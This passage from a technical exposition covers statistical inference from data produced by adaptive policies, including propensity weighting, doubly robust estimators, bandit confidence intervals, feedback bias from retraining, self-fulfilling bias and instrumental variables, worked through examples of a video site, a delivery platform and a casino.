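The average score over all users therefore estimates what a would earn if everyone saw it. This holds without a model of how users behave, as long as e is above zero and the site's choice is a random draw with probability e.

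To evaluate a new policy π, the analyst multiplies each recorded reward by π(a)/e(a), the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The expected value of this product for one user is Σ e(a) × (π(a)/e(a)) × Y(a) = Σ π(a)Y(a), which is the user's average reward under π.

Suppose the video site logs 1,000 users. Half are heavy users, who click either item 20 per cent of the time, and half are light users, who click either item 4 per cent of the time. The site shows B to heavy users with probability 0.9 and to light users with probability 0.1. On average the log then looks like this:

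| Users | Item | Displays | Clicks | Probability of the display | Clicks / probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | B | 450 | 90 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Light | B | 50 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Heavy | A | 50 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Light | A | 450 | 18 | 0.9 | 20 |

The raw click rate is 92/500, or 18.4 per cent, for B and 28/500, or 5.6 per cent, for A. The items are equally good, but nine tenths of B's displays went to heavy users. After weighting, each item has a click rate of 120/1,000, or 12 per cent, which is the true rate. Heavy users now make up half of the weighted audience for each item, so the item shown is no longer related to the user's inclination to click.

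Weighting also works when the policy learns as it goes. The probability at each date may depend on everything that happened earlier, because the expected score is still correct given that history. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, point out that the average score divides by the total number of rounds, which doesn't depend on chance. An arm's ordinary average is biased downward because it divides by the number of times the arm was pulled, which is random.

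### What the log has to contain

The site's earlier log made A look better than B by 0.22 because it lacked the signal that the policy had used. Storing one number per display would have been enough to correct this: the propensity, or the probability with which the policy chose the item it showed. With the propensities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the log, weighting recovers the true rates, 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, even if the analyst doesn't know what the signal was. The analyst needs user features only if the new policy depends on them.

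Zhan and colleagues assume that the log records the probability of the chosen action but not of the alternatives. Production policies may be large neural networks that change constantly, so keeping a full copy of every version is cumbersome. They also advise against estimating the probabilities afterwards, because each version of a changing policy may have produced only one data point.

Propensities cannot be reconstructed if the policy used an input that the log lacks. In the 1,000-user log, B accounts for half of all displays. An analyst who cannot see which users are heavy would put every propensity at 0.5 and get a weighted rate for B of 92/0.5 = 184 per 1,000 users, or 18.4 per cent, which is the same as the raw rate. The site has to store the probability at the moment of choice, for the item that actually appeared. If a later filter swaps some items, the stored number is no longer the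 probability of what was displayed.

### Large weights

Only two of the clicks on B came from light users, but each of those clicks counts ten times. One more would raise the estimate by one percentage point. If the mix of users stays fixed, the standard deviation of the estimate for B is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if the site had shown B to everyone with probability one half. The weights can also add up to the wrong total. If the site happens to show B to 60 light users instead of the expected 50, the weights for B sum to 1,100 for 1,000 users, and the estimated click rate would be 110 per cent if everyone clicked.

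Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users prevents this absurdity but introduces a small bias. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found that the biased version tended to be more accurate, though no method was consistently best. Their logging policies did not learn during data collection, so the comparison shows how estimators handle large weights and long sequences of actions, but not how they handle logs from a learning system.

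Sequences of actions are harder to correct for because the weights multiply. If a policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each recorded action, the weight is 2 after one step and more than a million after 20. A few histories then dominate the average.

Another remedy is to raise every propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.2, a light user's click on B counts five times instead of ten. The estimate falls from 12 to 11 per cent on average, but its standard deviation falls from 1.7 to 1.2 points, and the typical error is slightly smaller. Many researchers prefer to discard all observations with a propensity below 10 per cent, which changes the population the estimate describes. *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (2025) finds that flooring can give comparable precision while keeping those observations, with valid intervals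 under stated conditions.

### The doubly robust estimator

A different way to reduce the variance is to predict rewards first and use weighting only to correct the predictions. Let m be a model's prediction of the reward for item a. The doubly robust estimator, also known as augmented inverse propensity weighting, gives each user the score

m + (1/e)(Y − m) if the site showed a, and m otherwise.

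Its two halves guard against different failures. If the model is wrong, the weighted correction removes its error. If the stored probability is wrong, a correct model leaves nothing to correct on average. Writing μ for the true mean reward, e for the true probability and ê for the stored one, the bias is

(m − μ)(1 − e/ê),

which is zero if either factor is zero. For light users and item B, μ is 0.04 and e is 0.1. Suppose the model predicts 0.05 and the log has 0.2 for the probability. The model alone is off by 0.01 and weighting alone by −0.02, but the combination is off by only 0.005.

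A doubly robust estimate can be badly off when both the model and the logged propensities are wrong, and understating a propensity is much more dangerous than overstating it. Suppose the model's error is 0.01 and the true probability of the action is 0.10, but the log records 0.02. The error in the combined estimate is the model's error multiplied by one minus the ratio of the true probability to the logged one. That second factor is −4 here, so the combined estimate is off by −0.04, four times the model's own error.

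If a system stores its probabilities correctly, the second factor is always zero, and the model only reduces variance. How much it helps depends on how predictable the outcome is. In the click example, even perfect predictions lower the standard deviation for B only from 1.70 to 1.68 points, because nearly all the noise comes from whether a given user happens to click. Suppose the site measures viewing time instead, and heavy users average 60 minutes and light users 10, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes in both groups. The standard deviation of B's estimated average then falls from 0.89 minutes to 0.37. In the simulations in *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (2025), adding a model substantially shortened intervals, and coverage stayed reliable.

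The prediction for each round may use only data from earlier rounds. If the model was fitted to the reward it predicts, its error is related to the error in that reward, and the proof of unbiasedness fails. Hadad and colleagues note that under this restriction the estimate is unbiased even if the model is badly wrong.

### When propensities shrink

A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true value in 95 per cent of repetitions. This percentage is called its coverage. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, achieves this coverage if the errors follow a bell curve. A weighted average of a learning system's data may be correct on average even though its errors don't follow a bell curve, so the usual interval may not have 95 per cent coverage.

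Hadad and colleagues illustrate the problem with two identical arms whose rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. In the first half of the experiment, the system chooses each arm with probability 0.5. In the second half, it chooses the arm with the higher first-half average with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Each weighted score has variance 1/e, where e is the probability of choosing that arm. The first arm's second-half scores therefore have a variance of about 1.1 if it had the higher first-half average and 10 if it did not. Over many repetitions, its estimates are a mixture of precise and imprecise ones. In a million simulated runs of a million rounds each, the weighted estimates were centred on the true value but had heavy tails.

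The problem is worse with a real bandit, because it keeps lowering the probabilities of arms that look bad. Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. If two arms are equally good, the algorithm may settle on either one or keep switching between them, so the variance of the estimate differs from run to run no matter how long the experiment lasts. Setting a minimum probability for every arm doesn't fix this by itself.

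Hadad and colleagues average the doubly robust scores with a second set of weights. The simplest choice makes each round's weight proportional to √e. A score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/e, and weighting by √e multiplies that variance by e, so every round contributes about the same amount of noise in every run. In the two-stage example, the standard error after an unlucky start falls by a fifth. More importantly, the distribution of the error divided by its standard error approaches a bell curve. The weights introduce a small bias, which disappears as the experiment grows. The proof requires each arm's probability to fall more slowly than 1/t, so the algorithm must explore somewhat more than one built purely to maximize reward.

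They tested the method on three arms under Thompson sampling, with a minimum probability of t^(−0.7)/3 for each arm at round t. The arms had true means of 1, 1 and 1 in one setting, 1, 1.1 and 1.2 in another, and 1, 1.5 and 2 in a third. Experiments ran for up to 100,000 rounds, with about 100,000 repetitions. Nominal 95 per cent intervals around the ordinary averages contained the true mean far too rarely when the arms were equal or nearly so. Intervals around the adaptively weighted estimates had roughly correct coverage in all three settings, even for the worst arm in the third, which received only about 50 of the 100,000 pulls.

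When choosing a policy, it matters more to rank the candidates correctly than to have bell-shaped errors. Zhan and colleagues estimate each candidate policy's value with doubly robust scores and pick the policy with the highest estimate. They weight each round in proportion to its guaranteed minimum action probability, so that rounds whose scores could be very large count for less, and they use the same weights for all candidates. Halving the worst-case regret takes about four times as much data if the minimum stays constant, and 16 times as much if it falls as 1/√t. In their experiments, the method still found good policies when the algorithm that collected the data had relied on a wrong model and neglected the best actions.

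### Comparing within batches

Many systems update their policy once a day or once a week, not after every user. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, use this to avoid the weights altogether. Within one batch the probabilities are fixed, so the difference between two arms' averages is an ordinary experimental comparison. Their method, batched least squares, divides each batch's difference by that batch's own standard error to get a Z-statistic, and combines k batches as

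Z = (Z₁ + … + Z_k) / √k.

Earlier results determine how many users see each arm in the next batch, but dividing each batch's estimate by its standard error removes the effect of those numbers. For large batches, each Z-statistic follows the same bell curve whatever happened before, and so does their combination.

Pooling all batches first, as ordinary least squares does, fails when the arms are tied. Zhang and colleagues prove that each arm's share of pulls then stays random even with unlimited data, and that the estimate's errors are not normally distributed. Exact ties are rare in practice, but a difference that is small compared with the noise has nearly the same effect at any realistic sample size.

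In their main simulation, two arms had equal means, each batch had 25 pulls, and the probability of choosing either arm stayed between 0.1 and 0.9. Over 100,000 runs, they counted how often a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent reported a difference, or equivalently, how often a 95 per cent interval excluded zero. Ordinary least squares produced false alarms more than 5 per cent of the time. Hadad and colleagues' estimator was less reliable than the batched method up to about 300 pulls in total. From 500 pulls on, its false-alarm rate stayed at the nominal level, and it was slightly better than the batched method at detecting real differences. Deshpande and colleagues' correction kept false alarms down but seldom detected real differences.

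Batches have a larger advantage when click rates drift. Suppose two equally good items have a click rate of 20 per cent on Monday and 10 per cent on Tuesday, with 1,000 users each day. The site shows B with probability 0.5 on Monday and 0.9 on Tuesday. Pooling the displays gives 13.6 per cent for B and 18.3 per cent for A, because most of B's displays came on Tuesday, when click rates were lower. Plain inverse propensity weighting gives 15 per cent for both. The √e weights give Tuesday more weight for B than for A, so the estimates become 14.3 per cent for B and 16.9 per cent for A. Comparing the items within each day correctly gives a difference of zero on both days. Hadad and colleagues suggest that applying one common weight to the difference between the two arms' scores may also be more robust to drift.

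### Judging the learner itself

A company may want to know how well its learning algorithm performs rather than how good each arm is. The algorithm's average recorded reward is an unbiased estimate of this, but a single run gives little information about how much that average would vary between runs. The site that showed a new item until its average fell below 0.5 is an extreme case. In two runs out of three it drops the item and earns 0.5 per user from then on. In the third it keeps the item and earns 0.6, so the expected long-run rate is 0.533. After 100,000 users, the usual 95 per cent interval extends about 0.003 on either side of the run's average, which is close to either 0.5 or 0.6, so the interval almost never contains 0.533.

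Propensities do not help here because the policy under evaluation produced the log, so every weight π(a)/e is 1. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, instead estimate each arm's reward distribution from the log, run the algorithm thousands of times against those estimates, and widen the interval to reflect the uncertainty in them. In one test, they estimated what Thompson sampling would earn over 500 rounds with three arms that pay off with probability 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6. Over 1,000 repetitions, their nominal 90 per cent intervals were generally wider than those from standard methods but had reliable coverage, while the standard methods often fell well short. The method still needs a log with enough exploration, so it would not help the site above, which stops collecting data on an item after dropping it.

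Other recent work changes the algorithm so that ordinary confidence intervals become valid. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) inflates the algorithm's uncertainty by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length of the experiment. Each arm's share of the pulls then becomes predictable, and in simulations coverage returns to its nominal level with a modest loss of reward. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) reports the same pattern for two such modifications. Their 95 per cent intervals had close to 95 per cent coverage, while coverage under the unmodified algorithm stayed clearly below that level. These guarantees concern simple bandits. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports that popular algorithms that use information about each user may never stabilise if their model of rewards is wrong, which undermines later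 inference.

In *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, Song, Williams and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies published since 2010. Where the measure was relevant, 23 of 32 studies reported the false-alarm rate, but only 5 of 12 measured the coverage of their intervals and 8 of 35 the bias of their estimates.

### Where there is no overlap

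Weighting cannot make up for missing overlap. Suppose the video site had never shown B to light users. The only weighted clicks on B would then be the 100 from heavy users, and the estimate would be 10 per cent instead of 12. An analyst should check the sum of the weights before trusting the estimate, because 10 per cent would not look suspicious. Here the weights would sum to about 500 instead of about 1,000, the number of users.

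Deterministic policies, such as UCB1 or a recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted click rate, have this problem everywhere. Wang and colleagues suggest subtracting the bias that their formula predicts, which works only for algorithms that the formula covers. Hadad and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which are intervals built to hold at all dates at once. These need no propensities and remain valid even if the analyst stops when the results look good. But they tend to be wide and require a known limit on how much rewards can vary. They also cannot show how B would do among light users if no light user ever saw it.

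Very small action probabilities are nearly as bad as zero. In simulated early-phase clinical trials, *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) found that doubly robust intervals after Thompson sampling could fail for treatments the algorithm had rarely assigned, even when the analysis began only after many patients. The intervals had better coverage under a version of the algorithm that spread patients more evenly across treatments.

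Some errors remain even with correct propensities and full overlap. Randomising the action does not correct a reward that the system measures wrongly, nor does weighting individual users' outcomes separate the effects of two policies that train on each other's data.

### What exploration costs

Overlap comes from sometimes taking an action that looks worse, and the users who receive it bear the cost. On the site where B has a click rate of 0.5 and A has 0.4, each random display of A loses 0.1 clicks on average. To know A's rate with a standard error of one percentage point, the site needs 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.01² = 2,400 random displays, which cost 240 clicks. A standard error of half a point takes 9,600 displays and costs 960 clicks. In general,

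(standard error)² × expected clicks lost = p(1 − p) × Δ,

where p is A's click rate and Δ is the gap between the items. Twice the precision costs four times as much.

According to the formula, exploration gives up little reward when the actions are nearly equal, which is also when the ordinary intervals are least reliable. It gives up much more when the alternative is much worse, but then a rough estimate is usually enough to rule the alternative out. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) cites work by Simchi-Levi and Wang that describes the designs whose estimation error cannot be reduced without increasing regret. If the effects change over time, data from old exploration lose their value, and the site has to keep giving up reward to explore.

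Losing a click matters little, but in a drug trial the same formula counts patients who did not recover. Researchers often adopt adaptive designs to give fewer patients the worse treatment, so these trials produce the least evidence about the treatment that appears worse. Investigators who expect to need that evidence later have to set a minimum probability of assigning each treatment before the trial starts, because weighting the data afterwards cannot replace observations of patients who never received the treatment.

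## Reward measurements whose error moves with the action

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for how often the system took each action, but it does not correct errors in the recorded rewards. On the food-delivery platform, riders press customers harder for good ratings when bonuses are larger, so the error in the ratings grows with the bonus and makes large bonuses look better than they are. If every rating were half a star too high, the error would not affect the choice of bonus, because the difference in ratings between small and large bonuses would stay the same.

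Li and colleagues study a manager who estimates the value of bonuses from such data, changes the bonuses to match the estimate, and repeats the process on the new data. The process stops only when the estimate agrees with the policy that produced the data, which can happen even when both are wrong.

### The delivery platform

In the model, S is the number of monthly active users, A is the strength of the bonuses, and the platform's true reward in one period is

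r = θ\*SA − ½A².

The first term is the gain from motivated riders, which is larger on a larger platform. The second is a loss, such as from the risks that hurried riders take. The platform knows the loss but not θ\*, the effectiveness of the bonuses. If today's bonuses do not affect tomorrow's number of users, the best bonus is A = θ\*S. The recorded reward exceeds the true one by βA² on average, so β measures how fast the error grows with A.

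Suppose the platform sets its bonuses by the rule A = θS, where θ may differ from θ\*. To estimate θ\*, it adds the cost ½A² back to the recorded reward and regresses the sum on SA. On average the sum is θ\*SA + βA². Since A = θS, the error βA² equals βθ × SA, and the sum becomes

(θ\* + βθ) × SA.

The estimate therefore settles at θ\* + βθ, which is too high by βθ. The expected error is an exact multiple of the input, so the regression line fits as well as it would with correct rewards, and inspecting the residuals will not reveal the bias.

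When β = 0.5, the error is ½A² on average, which cancels the cost, so the recorded reward leaves the cost out. The platform believes the cost has already been subtracted, so it adds the cost back and credits the bonuses with that amount. Li and colleagues note that such an error can arise, for example, when a firm forgets to measure the indirect costs of strong incentives.

### What retraining adds

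The platform adopts its estimate as the new policy, runs it long enough to collect plenty of data, and estimates again. Each round turns a policy θ into θ\* + βθ. With θ\* = 0.25 and β = 0.5, a platform that starts with the right policy goes through the following steps. The rewards are for a fixed number of users, scaled so that the best possible true reward is 100.

| Policy in use | Estimate from its data | Recorded reward | True reward |
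|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.375 | 0.4375 | 300 | 75 |
| 0.4375 | 0.469 | 350 | 44 |
| 0.469 | 0.484 | 375 | 23 |
| 0.5 (limit) | 0.5 | 400 | 0 |

The recorded reward rises in every round and ends at twice its starting value, while the true reward falls to zero. A manager who watched only the recorded reward would conclude that retraining was working.

The limit is the value that reproduces itself, θ = θ\* + βθ, or

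θ = θ\* / (1 − β).

The distance to this limit shrinks by the factor β in each round, so the platform approaches the same limit whether it starts with a good policy or a bad one. From a policy of 1, the estimates are 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, and they approach the same 0.5. Li and colleagues compare the effect to the multiplier in macroeconomics, in which each round of spending becomes income that people partly spend again.

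Half of the final bias in this example would exist without retraining. If the platform had kept the correct policy and estimated once, its estimate would already have been off by the ordinary bias, βθ\* = 0.125. Retraining adds another 0.125. In general, retraining adds β²θ\*/(1 − β), which is β/(1 − β) times the ordinary bias. That is a ninth of the ordinary bias when β is 0.1 and nine times the ordinary bias when β is 0.9. Li and colleagues use "reinforcement bias" first for the total, βθ\*/(1 − β), and then for the part that arises because the agent adjusts its policy. The second meaning is more useful because it separates the bias that better measurement would have to fix from the bias a company could avoid by not retraining.

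When β reaches 1, the estimates never converge. They rise by θ\* in every round, from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75 and so on, and when β is above 1 the steps get larger. A real platform would eventually run out of money, and the simple formula for the error would probably stop holding well before that. A negative β, which means that stronger bonuses make the record understate the true reward, has a milder effect. With β = −0.5, the ordinary bias is −0.125, and retraining removes a third of it, bringing the estimate to 0.167. At β = −1, the estimates alternate between 0.25 and 0 forever.

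More experimentation with bonuses would not help, because random trials would only make the platform's estimate of the recorded reward more accurate. That reward is on average θ\*SA − (½ − β)A², and when β is below 0.5, the policy that maximizes it is θ\*/(1 − 2β). With β = 0.3, retraining ends at 0.357, where the platform still earns 82 per cent of the best true reward. A platform that tried many bonus levels at random and fitted the recorded reward accurately would go to 0.625 and make a loss. When β is 0.5 or more, the recorded reward never stops rising with the bonus. Research on performative prediction similarly distinguishes a policy that is stable under retraining, here 0.357, from one that scores best on the data it produces, here 0.625. Developers who reward a chatbot for users' approval run a similar risk if some answers please users without being right.

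### Errors that depend on the state

The calculations so far assume that bonuses do not affect the number of users later. Li and colleagues also let stronger bonuses attract users through better service, with next period's users given by c₁S + c₂A plus noise. They report the total bias for θ\* = 0.25, c₁ = 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.95:

| β | c₂ = 0 | c₂ = 0.2 | c₂ = 0.4 | c₂ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
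| 0.1 | 0.0278 | 0.0280 | 0.0285 | 0.0295 |
| 0.3 | 0.1071 | 0.1084 | 0.1124 | 0.1198 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2572 | 0.2835 | 0.3620 |

The bias grows by 6 per cent across the top row and by 45 per cent across the bottom row. A likely reason is that the platform also expects to earn the inflated return on the users whom bonuses attract, so it overrates them too. The table covers one set of parameters, and Li and colleagues conclude only that such dependence may amplify the bias.

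Retraining can also reduce a bias. Suppose that ratings are inflated when the platform is busy, whatever the bonus, so that the expected error is βS². Under the policy A = θS, this error equals (β/θ) × SA, and the estimate converges to θ\* + β/θ. With θ\* = 0.25 and β = 0.125, a platform that starts from the correct policy first gets an estimate of 0.75, three times the true value. The larger bonuses that follow make SA vary more while the error stays the same size, so the error distorts the next estimate less. The next three estimates are 0.417, 0.55 and 0.477. With continued retraining the estimates settle at 0.5, which reduces the bias from its initial 0.5 to 0.25.

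In both cases, the effect of the feedback depends on how far the next estimate moves when the policy changes slightly. On the platform with gamed ratings, raising the policy by 0.01 raises the next estimate by 0.005. On the busy platform, near the limit, the same increase lowers the next estimate by 0.005. Disturbances die out on both platforms, but the response adds to the ordinary bias on the platform with gamed ratings and offsets it on the busy one.

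The argument so far is algebra based on an assumed error. For evidence from real companies, Li and colleagues use share buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares. Their data cover 5,666 purchases by 1,195 firms between 1996 and 2020. They measure the reward by how much a firm's share price outperformed those of similar firms in the days around an earnings announcement. The average purchase was 1.5 per cent of the firm's market value. Using an instrument-based learning algorithm, they estimated the optimum at 3.4 per cent, and they call the gap between the average and the optimum reinforcement bias.

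The data do not fully support that label. The study does not follow any firm through repeated rounds of estimating the value of buybacks and changing its policy, so it cannot show that such a loop produced the gap. Firms may also have bought less because they were short of cash, or because a few days of share prices are a poor guide to what a buyback is worth. Firms that had announced more buybacks in the past were closer to the estimated optimum, which would be unexpected if the bias grew with each round of decisions. But the regression behind that finding explains at most 2 per cent of the variation between cases, so it is weak evidence either way.

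### Self-fulfilling bias

On the delivery platform, every policy keeps producing data for every size of S, and the data are wrong in the same way throughout. A different problem arises when the estimate determines which cases enter the data. *Self-fulfilling Bandits* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2021) studies this problem with two arms. The safe arm gives a known reward of c in every situation, and the risky arm gives a reward of αv, where v describes the situation and the learner has to estimate α.

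On the video site, the safe arm could be a familiar item that brings in c minutes of viewing from any user, and the risky arm a new item that brings in αv minutes from a user with score v. The site should show the new item to everyone with a score above c/α. The recorded reward also contains an error ε that is related to the score. Li, Luo and Zhang give the example of consumer sentiment, which may both bring older visitors to a website and make visitors click more. If the site does not record sentiment, a visitor's age is related to the error in clicks.

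The site estimates α by least squares from displays of the new item. If the estimate settles at α̂, the site shows the new item only to users with scores above c/α̂, so only those users are in the regression. Hence

α̂ = α + Cov(v, ε | v > c/α̂) / Var(v | v > c/α̂).

The fraction is the usual least-squares bias, except that the site computes it on users selected by α̂. Because α̂ appears on both sides, the equation describes a fixed point. Self-fulfilling bias is the difference between the bias at this fixed point and the bias the site would have if everyone saw the new item.

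Li, Luo and Zhang call the underlying mechanism endogeneity spillover. Let I be 1 when the site shows the new item and 0 otherwise. The recorded reward is then

R = c + αvI − cI + ε.

If the site chose items by tossing a coin, only vI would be endogenous, because the choice, I, would be unrelated to the error. When the choice depends on the score, I is also related to the error. Both inputs are then endogenous, and a repair aimed only at the score doesn't correct the endogeneity of I.

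### Three answers from one market

The fixed-point equation can have several solutions. In Li, Luo and Zhang's example, c is 1, the true α is 15, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone saw the new item, least squares would converge on 17. They choose the error so that data collected under a belief x lead to the estimate

17 − 80/x + 100/x².

This formula returns 2, 5 and 10 unchanged, but not the true value of 15. In 500 simulated runs of a greedy learner, most estimates ended at 2 or 10.

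The formula also explains why so few runs ended at 5. A learner that believes 5.5 collects data implying about 5.8, and one that believes 4.5 collects data implying about 4.2, so estimates move away from 5 on both sides. Estimates near 10 move back toward it. Near 2, the data also push estimates back, but the correction overshoots, so a belief of 2.2 produces data implying 1.3. A learner that pools all its data moves only slightly toward 1.3 and settles at 2. If the site instead retrained on the newest batch alone, its estimate would jump from 2.2 to 1.3, then to nearly 15, and from there approach 10. Discarding old data therefore frees the learner from the trap at 2, the worse of the two, as a limited window of data did for Keskin and Zeevi's seller.

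The two common outcomes differ greatly in how much viewing time they lose, because a biased estimate does serious damage only when it moves the cutoff past many users. With an estimate of 10, which is a third too low, the site shows the new item to users with scores above 0.1 instead of 0.067. It makes the wrong choice for 3 per cent of users and loses less than 0.01 minutes of viewing per user. With an estimate of 2, the site withholds the new item from everyone with a score below 0.5. It makes the wrong choice for 43 per cent of users and loses 1.4 minutes per user out of a possible 7.5.

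The estimate is low because of how the error changes with the score. On average, the error rises from about −14 minutes for users with the lowest scores to almost +5 at a score of 0.4, then falls to about −2 near 0.9. Among users with scores above 0.5, the error falls over most of the range as the score rises, which hides most of the new item's effect. The record would be quite different if it included users with lower scores, but a site that uses a value of 2 never shows them the new item.

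These errors are large for an item that brings in at most 15 minutes, and Li, Luo and Zhang chose them to produce the fixed points they wanted. They add that a suitable error can produce any number of fixed points at almost any values. The example therefore shows that such traps are possible, but not that they are common. Li, Luo and Zhang also conjecture that self-fulfilling bias could explain why similar companies stick to different practices and perform differently for years.

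A site could escape the trap at 2 simply by comparing average viewing times. Its data confirm the slope of 2 but not the predicted level of viewing. For users who see the new item, the site's formula predicts an average of 1.5 minutes, but the recorded average would be about 11. The familiar item brings in only 1 minute, so the site would have reason to question why half the users don't see the new one.

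Random displays would also reveal the truth here if the site used them to compare the items, because in this model the error depends on the user and is the same for both items. At a score of 0.4, the new item truly brings in 6 minutes and the familiar one 1. The recorded minutes are about 4.8 too high for each, so the difference of 5 minutes is correct. A regression on the new item's displays alone would give 17 rather than 15, even with perfectly random displays. The same comparison fails on the delivery platform, because the error there differs between weak and strong bonuses.

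### When selection adds no bias

Self-fulfilling bias disappears if the expected error is linear in the score v. If the expected error rises by b for each unit of v, the covariance of score and error among users above any cutoff is b times the variance of the score. The fraction in the fixed-point equation therefore equals b at every cutoff, and the estimate converges to α + b from any starting belief. Jointly normal scores and errors satisfy the linearity condition.

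With α = 15 and b = 2, the site's estimate is 17 whether it shows the new item to everyone or to a tenth of users. Selection doesn't change the ordinary bias of 2. When b is 0, the site gets the true value even from a selected group of users, so choosing users by a recorded score does not in itself bias the estimate.

With several inputs and two uncertain arms, endogenous data can do clear damage even without multiple fixed points. Li, Luo and Zhang simulated a case in which a hidden factor raised both one of the inputs and the recorded reward. They ran an upper-confidence-bound algorithm with ordinary least squares for 20,000 rounds and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The true effect of the endogenous input was 4 for one arm and 2 for the other, but the estimates averaged 4.68 and 2.53. The estimates varied so little between runs that none of the nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals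 contained the true value. The algorithm's exploration bonus did not prevent this, and its regret kept growing without slowing. The 2023 version of the paper, *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making*, keeps the same remedy of adding instruments to the learning algorithm.

### Information that the log omits

A log can also mislead even when its rewards are accurate, if whoever chose the actions used information that the log lacks. Stored propensities solved this problem for the video site, but human decision-makers cannot state how likely they were to choose differently, and may not know what influenced them.

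Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino that exploits influences its gamblers are unaware of. The casino has noticed that gamblers choose between two slot machines according to whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking. It programs the machines to sense both conditions and set payouts accordingly. The four combinations of these conditions are equally likely.

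| Gambler | Lights | Gambler's natural choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Not blinking | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15 per cent of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of 30 per cent, so an inspector pays randomly selected players to play a machine chosen at random. They win 30 per cent of the time on either machine, and the casino passes the inspection. By Pearl's definition the choice of machine is endogenous, because the win rate depends on whether the gambler or the inspector makes the choice.

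The inspector's experiment correctly measures the average payout of each machine, but it discards the gambler's inclination, which carries information about the hidden conditions. A gambler who is about to play either machine would win 45 per cent of the time by switching to the other. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose choosing the action with the highest expected reward given the action that the decision-maker was about to take. To learn those rewards, an experimenter records each intended choice before randomising the action.

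In simulations of 1,000 rounds, ordinary Thompson sampling had an average regret of about 150 wins, the same as choosing by coin toss, which loses 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 wins per round. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this regret grows linearly, so a longer experiment would not help. When the algorithm also used the gambler's intended choice as an input, the regret fell to 11. Adding data on what gamblers had won by following their own choices brought it below 1, so nearly all of the improvement came from recording the intended choice each round.

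The casino's machines are tied in both sets of data, but a log can also make the worse machine look better. In a second set of payouts, gamblers who chose for themselves won 40 per cent of the time on machine 1 and 15 per cent on machine 2. Under random assignment, they won 35 per cent of the time on machine 1 and 37.5 per cent on machine 2. A company that learned from the log would send everyone to machine 1, although machine 2 is slightly better on average. The best rule was again to reverse each gambler's choice, so that gamblers would win 45 per cent of the time.

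The bank that wants to replace its loan officer with a model could use the same procedure. If it asked the officer for a recommendation on each application and then made some of the loans at random, it would learn how applicants repay on average and how much the officer's impression adds to the file, and it might then keep the interviews. The procedure depends on getting an honest recommendation before the decision, which could be difficult if officers knew their recommendations might be overridden at random.

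Researchers disagree about how closely the casino example resembles real situations. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the situation far from contrived. Bareinboim and colleagues mention doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients, who are better nourished and more likely to recover anyway. Hidden factors that influence both treatment and recovery are a familiar reason for running randomised trials. It is less clear how often an intended choice reveals enough about those factors to improve on the trial's average result. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) noted that the evidence for the algorithm came from a toy example and that the algorithm had not been validated on realistic data.

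## Instrumental variables for data the policy produced

When a log omits something that influenced both the action and the outcome, the analyst can look for variation in the action that came from another source. Suppose the video site's log omits both the propensities and the signal that separates keen from casual users. The log does record which of two servers handled each visit, and the site assigns visits to servers at random. The first server works normally, but the second fails to load item B half the time and shows A instead.

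| | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who see A | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Click rate | 0.45 | 0.425 |

On the second server, the share of users who see A is 25 percentage points higher, and the click rate is 2.5 points lower. Each switch from B to A therefore reduces clicks by 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.1, which is the true effect. Comparing A's click rate with B's on the first server alone would make A look better by 0.22.

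### Two conditions and two regressions

The server is an instrument because it meets two conditions. It shifts the input, since users on the second server see A more often. It is also unrelated to the error, since the site assigns servers without regard to how keen users are, and the server affects clicks only through the item shown.

Two-stage least squares turns this comparison into two regressions. The first predicts the input from the instrument, which here gives 0.50 or 0.75 for the chance of seeing A. The second regresses the outcome on that prediction instead of the actual input, and its slope is −0.1. With one instrument z and one input x, the estimate converges on

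θ + Cov(z, ε) / Cov(z, x).

Ordinary least squares has the same formula with x in place of z. With several endogenous inputs, the method needs at least as many instruments.

We can confirm the first condition from the log, but not the second. If failed loads also slow the page and lower the second server's click rate by another 0.01, the estimate becomes −0.14. A small direct effect on the outcome like this one distorts the estimate more when the instrument is weaker. If the server failed only one time in 20, the share of users who see A would rise by 0.025 instead of 0.25, and the same 0.01 drop would make the estimate −0.5.

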